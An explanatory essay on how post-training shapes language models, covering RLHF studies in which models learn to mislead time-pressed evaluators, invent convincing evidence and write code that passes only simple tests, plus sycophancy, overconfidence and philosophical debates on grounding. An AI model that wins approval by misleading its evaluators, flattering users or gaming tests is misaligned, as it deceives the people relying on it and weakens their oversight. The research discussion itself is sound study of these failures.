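Approval figures alone can't reveal this. Let $c$ be the share of replies that are correct, $t$ the share of correct replies that people accept, and $f$ the share of wrong replies that they accept. The approval rate is

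$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half the replies are correct, and people accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They then accept 60% of replies overall. That rate would rise to 70% if the model became correct three quarters of the time, or if it stayed correct half the time but people accepted 60% of its wrong replies.

### A test with paid evaluators

Wen and colleagues measured all these quantities on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The starting model was Llama 2 7B, tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments. The team trained it with RLHF separately against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

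In the second task, a model trained from DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all, but in training it earned the reward if it passed the two simplest. The team chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 between evaluators and true correctness.

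Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether a reply came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong replies accepted |
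|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time. They also seem to have become more suspicious of good answers. The evaluators' error rate is $E = c(1-t) + (1-c)f$, and subtracting it from approval gives

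$$A - E = c\,(2t - 1)$$

This difference fell by 9.6 points in the first setting. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, the share of correct answers that the evaluators accepted fell by about 10 points.

Error rates rose for most evaluators (71%, 76% and 90% in the three settings), not just a few gullible ones. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

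Before RLHF, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by arguing for one option and ending with the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for its choice. It invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later evidence was more believable. One evaluator said they agreed with a reply about open-access journals because of the economic statistics it gave. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but they also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while the later program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full tests.

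Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed score caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small, and the evaluators worked under time pressure and could only judge whether a reply was correct. Evaluators with more time or skill might have done better. A more serious objection concerns what text the models and reward models had access to.

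### Stories with the endings cut off

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens during training. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. When that information was missing, the model being trained could only guess. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check the answer and could only favour arguments that sounded good. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

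Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with the full story available to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the training score rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the prompts.

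According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators can't check a long source for every reply either. That fairly describes much human feedback, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. The critique reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. In programming, the cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has shown that these flaws account for the result. The same programming setup produced more correct programs when the reward required passing every test.

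Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than the first study's title. Rewarding approval mostly improves persuasion if neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right from wrong. If both have it, answering correctly may be the easiest way to a higher score. It is still unknown how often ordinary RLHF resembles the first case, and this probably varies by task. InstructGPT's training, for example, roughly halved how often the model made things up when working from a given text.

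### Imitated style and rewarded persuasion

Supervised training can make a model seem more capable than it is, even without a reward. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that training a model to imitate a stronger chatbot's replies improved raters' opinion of the model more than it improved the model's abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar gap when GPT-4o preferred their LIMA-tuned model to one that was much better at mathematics. A model easily learns the tone of expert replies because it is much the same in every example, while the knowledge behind each reply is different.

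RLHF can have a similar effect on how carefully a model speaks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unsupported claims, and true statements that leave a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the evaluator's highest rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds also became more frequent.

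The effect should be clearest when the reward depends only on what another party believes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes such an experiment with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models argued court cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, before a larger model that reported how likely it was to convict. They were supposed to select from a fixed set of evidence, which made inventions easy to spot. After 100 training steps, they used false information and misrepresentation much more often. This is an extreme case, since training also rewards ordinary assistants for being useful, but the larger model provided the same kind of signal as a hurried human evaluator.

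### Agreeing with the user

A model can win approval by agreeing with people. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that early tests measured whether a model repeats a user's opinions, while later ones also measure how soon it gives way in a long argument and how readily it endorses what a user has done. In tests on personal advice, AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

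The usual explanation is that people prefer agreeable replies, so preference training teaches models to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops this view. But the explanation needs a comparison between training stages, which most tests of finished assistants can't provide. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three kinds of sycophancy at every stage of three open model families. For Olmo 3 7B, the scores were:

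| Test | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids criticising the user | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Preference training raised all three sycophancy scores for Olmo 3, but only one of six for the other two families, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. The four increases averaged 4.2 points. Instruction tuning often raised sycophancy more. For example, it nearly doubled SmolLM3's score on the flattery test, from 41.2% to 76.6%.

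Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of instruction data matters more than the preference stage. Their scores fit that conclusion, but instruction data often contains replies from other assistants, which may have learned to flatter through their own preference training. The largest late rise in the table, 11.7 points on agreement with opinions, came in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's recipe for that stage included open-ended chat scored by another model, which might explain the rise, but the experiment does not separate its effect from other possible causes.

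A count of changed answers also mixes two quantities, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out. A model may keep its answer because the user's claim had little influence, or because it was very sure beforehand. For multiple-choice questions, they measure the two separately. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ the answer that the user suggests, then

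$$\text{gap}_0 = \log \frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log \frac{p(\hat a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion and $p(\cdot \mid s)$ the probability with it. The model switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 1. A base model that favours its answer by 50% to 25% has a gap of 0.69 and can switch, while a tuned model that favours it by 80% to 10% has a gap of 2.08 and doesn't. The suggestion influenced both equally.

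Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of open models. Every base model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. This is sensible to learn from human text, where professors are more often right about their subject. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every tuned model dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even among answers that both held equally firmly. If the user named another option, most tuned models gave up firm answers nearly as readily as weak ones, which looks more like compliance than a change of mind.

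This seems to contradict the table, in which the Olmo base model gives up 78.4% of its correct answers, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used challenges that escalated to justifications and citations, filtered out incoherent free-text replies, and had another model judge the rest. A base model may keep its answer after a bare objection but change it after a longer text that argues for another, because it learned to continue such texts. The stage that makes a model sycophantic therefore depends on the kind of sycophancy, and the evidence does not support blaming preference training for all of it.

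### How sure a reply sounds

People also judge a reply by how confident it is. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

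ECE is the expected calibration error, $\text{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in a group, and $\text{conf}$ is the group's average confidence. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. If it reported 70% confidence every time instead, its error would be zero, but its confidence still couldn't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and signs such as hedging or refusing. Users see only the last two. A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and poorly calibrated in another.

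The best-known result comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.007, and post-training raised it to 0.074. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the documentation for nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Open models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template raised the error further, to 0.22. The error with the template varied widely between models, from 0.11 for Llama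 3.1 70B to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, so tuning doesn't necessarily cause a large loss of calibration.

Models reported 16 to 27 points more confidence in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's message than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it therefore improved calibration without any training. Yet models also abandon their own answers when a user objects, so the confidence a tuned model reports seems to be a poor guide to whether it will keep its answer.

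Confident mistakes matter most, because people and software are least likely to check them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their base models. This somewhat overstates the change, because near-certain correct answers also became more common. In the main results, 3–4% of the base models' near-certain answers were wrong, about what a calibrated model should produce, compared with 11–26% of the tuned models'. Two of the paper's tables give different counts for the same models, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both show a large increase. Asking again seldom helps, because most of the near-certain errors came back unchanged when the team sampled ten more answers.

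### Why rewards favour certainty

Several features of post-training contribute to this. Reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct, according to earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. When a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the loss never reaches zero, so continued training keeps widening the difference between their scores, even where the model has no knowledge to justify it. Huang and colleagues limit this difference based on how uncertain the model is. For Mistral 7B, trained for several passes through the data, the limit removed up to 35% of the errors that the model made with near certainty after ordinary preference training.

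Rewards for correct answers have a different flaw. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a model, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, compared with 60% if it always answers A. Always answering A therefore earns more reward, but the model's token probabilities then suggest complete certainty about an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

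Admitting ignorance doesn't pay either if "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn zero. A penalty for mistakes changes this. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $-\lambda$ for a wrong one, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

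Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed the effect in RLVR. As they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Dymetman's analysis shows that spreading probability over several correct replies earns the same reward as putting it all on one, so their claim that any model with the highest possible accuracy must do the latter is too strong. Still, a reward for accuracy alone does nothing to preserve a model's uncertainty.

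Earlier attempts to fix this added a calibration term to the reward, but accuracy fell. Ma and colleagues show that for an overconfident model, the parameter changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. In their method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then states its confidence. The answer tokens get a reward for correctness, and the confidence tokens get a separate reward for matching how often the model succeeds. DCPO estimates that success rate partly from the share of correct answers in a group of samples. If five of eight attempts at a problem are correct, a suitable confidence is about 63%.

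On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B gained as much accuracy from this method as from ordinary RLVR, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128. Post-training can therefore improve calibration if the reward depends on it. The method calibrates the stated confidence that users see, and it needs training problems with known answers. These tests don't show whether such a model would also state sensible confidence about legal or medical advice.

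### What an automatic check misses

Persuasive wording has no effect on a check that runs a program or compares a final answer with a key. Such rewards narrow the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^*$, but only for what the check tests. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was automatic, and training on it led to programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. If a bug shows up in one test out of ten, two randomly chosen tests miss it 81% of the time, and 34 tests miss it 3% of the time. Training makes undetected bugs more common than these odds suggest, because it reinforces the wrong programs that pass. Exploiting a reward in this way, known as reward hacking, may also affect how a model behaves outside the task.

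More tests therefore help. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, correctness rose and the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. But in question answering, the same change meant that the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure, which suggests that a model can become harder to learn from even as it becomes more accurate.

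In mathematics, checking the final answer doesn't assess the reasoning, or the model's confidence unless the developer adds a reward for it, as Ma and colleagues did. For many other questions, such as whether to sign a contract or how to reply to an angry colleague, no program can check the answer. Developers then go back to human judges, or to models that imitate them, and the reward again depends on what those judges notice.

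## Does reward training tie a model's words to the world?

When judges reward a model for naming the right capital, they make correct answers more likely. Some philosophers think such a reward can also make the model's internal states be about the city, where before they were only about words, and that no test score would reveal this change. If they are right, reward training can change what a model's internal states are about even when the model gains no new ability.

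### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry defines one unknown string of characters using others. The learner can find out which strings go together, but apparently never which of them means "horse". Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how symbols can refer to things in the world, and not just to other symbols, without relying on an outsider who already knows what they mean.

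Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the problem also arises for language models, which work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They retell a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that listens in on the telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies to each castaway in the other's place. Even if the castaways never notice, most people feel that the octopus's signal for "coconut" means something only to the humans who read it.

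Researchers use "grounding" for several kinds of link, such as connecting the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog or to facts in a database. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, neither of these links solves Harnad's problem, because each joins one representation to another without explaining how the image or the database came to be about dogs. Solving it requires *referential grounding*, a link between a representation and the thing it represents.

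### Information and selection

Their account of this link comes from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories about how states of a brain come to represent things. It has two conditions. First, the state must carry information about some condition $C$ in the world. In the simplest case, this means that $C$ is more probable when the state $s$ is present:

$$\Pr(C \mid s) > \Pr(C)$$

This condition alone is too weak, because every effect carries information about its cause in this sense. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken about anything.

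The second condition is that the state was selected, through evolution or learning, because it carried that information. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. Certain neurons in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges, and they fail at it when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge. This history of selection determines when a state is correct and when it is in error. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps both conditions and argues that language models can meet them without cameras or bodies.

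### From text to the world

The argument that tuning grounds a model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text carries information about the world, because the people who write it live in the world.
2. Next-token prediction directly selects only for predicting text.
3. Tuning for factual accuracy selects internal states that help the model say true things, and what is true depends on the world.
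4. A tuned model can therefore have states that meet both conditions, and the replies that those states help to produce are about the world too.

The first premise allows the connection between words and the world to be indirect. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but those who have only read about it in a newspaper can still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, they acknowledge that the comparison is limited because models trained on text rely on testimony for everything, whereas people rely on it only for some things.

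For the third premise, they imagine judges who compare pairs of replies and consider only which contains more truth. Suppose one reply gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney. Both are grammatical and sound equally helpful, so training makes the first more probable only because Canberra is the capital. Internal states that help the model tell the two replies apart survive or grow stronger because of that fact. The tuned model may still answer "Sydney" later, and the theory explains why that is an error and not merely an unusual string of words.

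In practice, preference training also rewards qualities other than accuracy, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects where tuning emphasised accuracy. But they think helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world. For example, advice on fixing a bicycle is helpful only if following it fixes the bicycle.

A state may also survive tuning without being selected, simply because nothing changed it, and a KL penalty makes this more likely. In that case, the state's contribution to accurate answers does not explain its survival. To support the third premise, researchers would have to show that tuning would have weakened the state if it had led to false answers. They could tune a second copy of the model with the preferences reversed and compare the two. The philosophical argument requires the state's survival to depend on the accuracy of the answers it leads to, even if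 tuning builds nothing new.

### Reference without understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand language, have minds or know what they mean. The neurons that detect edges represent edges without understanding them. A reader commenting on the blog post objected that engineers also adjust the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves successfully. An account that finds content in single neurons is easy to satisfy, and some simple devices may well satisfy it. A model that satisfies it has something that understanding may require, but may still be very far from understanding.

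This limit also matters for an objection the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raises in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, so Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure such as fine-tuning should decide whether their words are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its words refer to anything are separate questions. Many simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a system could produce impressive text without having such states.

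The reply is consistent, but if reference has nothing to do with the quality of the output, then gaining it cannot explain why a tuned model's replies are better or why assistants seem to understand so much.

### Whether prediction is enough

Later versions of the argument weaken the second premise. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's direct task, predicting the next token, from what it may have to do to predict well. People can express the same fact in a huge number of ways. Tracking the fact takes less storage than memorising every sentence about it, so training on prediction can favour states that track it.

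Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they edited the activations to change a piece from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model was therefore using this information to predict moves.

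A game is a favourable case because anyone who knows its few fixed rules can work out the position from the list of moves alone, whereas nobody can work out today's weather in Paris from the rules of French. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore claim only that prediction may be enough in some limited domains. They also suggest that worked examples in a prompt can set up a task with its own standard of success, such as matching colour words to the numbers that screens use for colours. A base model would then select suitable internal states as it answers, without any change to its parameters.

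When developers compare versions of a base model on tests and continue with the one that scores best, they add another kind of selection to pretraining. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, similarly notes that people select language models for their capabilities as well as training them to predict tokens. If that counts as selection, a base model's states may have been kept partly because they helped produce correct answers. The second premise would then describe the training loss but not the whole process that produced the model.

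### Other ways for words to refer

Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions, which differ over whether a model learns only how expressions relate to each other or also refers to things:

| What the position holds | Base model | Chatbot trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn only patterns of word forms | No meaning | No meaning |
| Models learn how expressions relate to each other | Relations between words | Relations between words |
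| An internal model of the world supplies reference | Refers to things | Refers to things |
| Chains of communication supply reference | Refers to things | Refers to things |
| Human feedback supplies reference | Relations between words | Refers to things |

Reward training makes a difference only if human feedback is what gives a model's words their reference. Søgaard attributes the view that feedback does this to the philosopher Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière. The attribution fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from tuning but not their later argument from prediction.

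Butlin published his argument in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By Søgaard's account, it draws on the idea that people share concepts through language. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" for elms by relying on people who can. Butlin expected chatbots to share human concepts in a similar way, because they would depend heavily on what the people talking to them say. He set three conditions for this. The machine must defer to experts, so that it stops applying a concept to something once it learns that experts don't. It must treat repeated uses of a word as being about the same thing. Its use of the concept must also vary with the things that fall under it.

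Søgaard replies that base models meet these conditions too, if the people who wrote the training texts count as experts. Pretraining on many texts that call whales mammals corrects a model that has been treating them as fish. A conversation lets a user correct a particular mistake directly, but the model can be corrected without one.

Some researchers look for reference in a model's internal structure. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that a model's activations refer to things and can be true or false. They rely on experiments that read information about the world out of the activations, so they don't need to appeal to tuning. Søgaard adds that models arrange words so similarly across languages that researchers can match words between two languages without a bilingual dictionary. Similar methods can link word vectors to representations of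 images.

Matching two languages doesn't by itself answer Harnad, since a learner could line up the entries in a Chinese dictionary and a Japanese one without learning what any of them mean. Søgaard calls this kind of link *weak* referential semantics because it connects the model to another representation of the world instead of to the world itself. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that a similarity in structure is not enough to ground a model's states. The similarity could ground them if the model's use of it explained the model's success at a task, and experiments would have to determine whether this happens.

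The other source of reference that needs no tuning is a chain of communication. A person is called James because someone gave him that name and others picked it up, not because he fits a description. A model's word "Paris" could likewise refer to the city because the model got it from writers who used it that way. Søgaard finds this too permissive on its own, because a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would belong to the same chain. He combines the two sources, suggesting that colour words might refer mainly through an internal model of how colours are arranged, and proper names mainly through communication.

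Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all such accounts of what models write. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They also reject the reply that a model can borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers. Their argument concerns only the text a model produces, so a model's internal states could still carry information about the world. But if they are right, the argument from tuning fails at its last step, which infers meaningful replies from grounded internal states.

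### Does the link belong to the raters?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues against the third premise on the grounds that judges can reward only what they believe to be true. It applies the same theory of representation and concludes that pretrained states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. The paper also argues that a system can understand something without having states directed at the world. Since Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for reference without understanding, neither result would settle what a model understands.

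*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) compares the model with a frog. If the frog's fly detector fires at shadows instead of flies, the frog goes hungry, so the world corrects the error directly. A person who rates a model's replies compares them with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. On this view, the model is connected to the world only through the rater.

Borrowing might be enough, as it seems to be for people who talk about uranium. Cojocariu answers that having a cause in the past differs from being connected in the present. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but a model's states for "fire" do not change when a fire goes out. In his example, settlers take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside would kill them. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until its developers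 train it on text the settlers have written.

The advice would be terrible, but it could still be about air. A relative on Earth who knew nothing about Mars might suggest the same thing, and nobody would doubt what "air" referred to. But the relative, unlike the model, has breathed air. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system needs first-hand contact with some things before it can refer to others through testimony. Cojocariu thinks it does, because he holds that words attach to existing patterns of experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a suitable history of training is enough. Comparing base and tuned models can't settle this, because neither has the experience that Cojocariu requires.

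### Raters who share a false belief

The claim about human beliefs is easier to test. Suppose that raters are wrong about 5% of the questions in a training set, and that they all make the same mistakes. A model that always gives the true answer gets a reward on 95% of the questions, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe gets a reward on all of them. Training therefore favours the raters' beliefs over the truth where they differ.

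If each rater instead makes random mistakes on 5% of the questions, a model can't predict the mistakes from the prompt. The true answer still earns a reward 95% of the time, and no other strategy does better. Random mistakes therefore add noise to the reward, but unlike shared mistakes, they leave the true answer as the best one to give.

The comparison with the frog makes the problem worse for the argument from tuning. Under the theory, a frog's strike at a pellet can count as an error because it brings the frog no food. But in this part of its training, a model gets its full reward for repeating a misconception that its raters share, so the theory gives no clear reason to count the answer as an error.

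Defenders can point out that a training set covers thousands of questions. If the same internal states help with all of them, those states may survive mainly because true answers usually win approval. Critics can answer that the raters' beliefs explain every reward, including the rewards for false answers. Both explanations are accurate but incomplete, since the facts usually shaped the beliefs and the beliefs determined the rewards. Teleosemantics needs a rule for choosing which link in that chain the states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of content as scientific explanations, which need not remove every ambiguity, so they regard old worries about such choices as misguided. Here, however, the choice determines whether tuning makes a state represent the world or opinions about it.

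The state may instead represent neither. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features that matter for reward but match no human concept. Post-training can teach a model to win approval without being correct, and a state selected for that purpose might track something like "an answer that a hurried reader will accept".

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the humans who supply their data and feedback, and that humans can easily distort those truths. A source that can distort the truth can still support reference, since people learn about distant events from unreliable newspapers. But human feedback links a model to the facts more weakly when people don't check them. If a rater looks up the capital of Australia instead of answering from memory, she brings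 a fact into training that may contradict her own belief.

### A reward from running code

With RLVR, code that crashes fails the test even if every human reviewer liked it. The objection from human beliefs is therefore much weaker for RLVR, and so is the claim that training selects only for acceptable language.

Such a reward depends on a narrow set of facts, however. Running a program shows what it does on certain inputs, so training can favour states that track the behaviour of programs. It doesn't follow that the word "Paris" inside one of those programs has become tied to the city. People also write most tests, so the expected results still depend on what people believe. Suppose a programmer wrongly thinks that 1900 was a leap year and writes a test that expects February 1900 to have 29 days. The test will reliably reward code that returns the wrong number, because it checks the output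 against the programmer's belief about the calendar rather than the calendar itself.

Training a language model on the results of using a tool matters more for grounding than giving it access to the tool. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point with robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but its developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Adding the robot therefore gave the language model no new grounding. In RT-2, developers trained the model to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve a goal. Training could then preserve internal states because they helped the robot pick up the right object. By the same reasoning, a language model gains no new grounding from merely running code, but training it on the results can give it internal states about what the code does.

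Current agents often combine a model with search, memory and code execution. A file the agent has just read can change what it does next, which gives the whole system something closer to the present connection that Cojocariu requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the model, a planning component or the whole loop of model and tools would represent the file.

### Identical weights, different histories

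The selection condition implies that two models can have exactly the same weights but differ in what their states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. They imagine an ordinary tuned model and a second model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to the first's. Both give the same reply to every prompt, but only the trained model's states refer to anything, because nothing selected the other model's states. In a second version, a base model acquires a tuned model's weights by coincidence after pretraining. Its states would have whatever grounding prediction can supply, but would lack whatever the tuned model gained from preference training.

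Søgaard considers this absurd and offers a more realistic case. Suppose a base model already does so well in dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. Developers upload the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and other people copy both versions. On Butlin's view, some of these files would understand language and others would not, although no one could find a difference between them. The result would be hardly more plausible if fine-tuning had changed one parameter at the hundredth decimal place.

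The objection is stronger against a claim about understanding than against one about reference. People readily accept that identical objects can differ because of their history, as a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery. They find it harder to accept that one of two identical systems understands a sentence and the other doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a claim only about reference, so they can treat the difference as one of history. Their theory also offers an answer to Søgaard's case, because fine-tuning that changes nothing may not have selected anything. Fine-tuning would count as selection only if it would have changed the states had they led to worse answers.

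A similar question arises in ordinary training, where no coincidence is involved. Olmo 3's base model learned from o4-mini's reasoning. If rewards for correct answers grounded some of o4-mini's states, it is unclear whether Olmo inherited that grounding, because Olmo learned to predict the text and its training loss did not depend on whether the text was true. On a strict reading of the theory, Olmo's states would be grounded only if Olmo itself were rewarded for correct answers, even if its answers were already as accurate as o4-mini's.

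## Where an assistant's character and values are set

Base models learn from novels, news reports and forum posts in which AI systems help people, deceive them or try to take over the world. Developers then train these models to answer as AI assistants. A model is *aligned* if it acts as its developers and users intend, and equally capable models can differ widely in how aligned they are. Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's honesty, aims and manner comes from the text it learned to predict and how much from later training.

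### The persona selection model

The best-known account is *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, during pretraining, because predicting text requires it. For example, to continue a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the general idea.

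The theory distinguishes the Assistant from the language model that produces its words, as readers distinguish a character from the novelist. A base model can already play a rough version of the Assistant if the prompt is written as a dialogue. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Post-training changes the character's traits, but on this view the model still produces what that character would probably write.

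A strict version of the theory treats training as Bayesian updating. Training on a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ then raises the probability of every character $c$ who would be likely to write it:

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(y \mid x, c')}$$

$P(c)$ is the probability the model assigned to character $c$ beforehand, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that this character would give reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bayesian reading of KL-penalised reward training has the same form, with whole replies in place of characters. Because one character answers every prompt, training on one kind of request can change the replies to all the others. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat too strong, but they expect training to work roughly this way.

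### Insecure code and old names for birds

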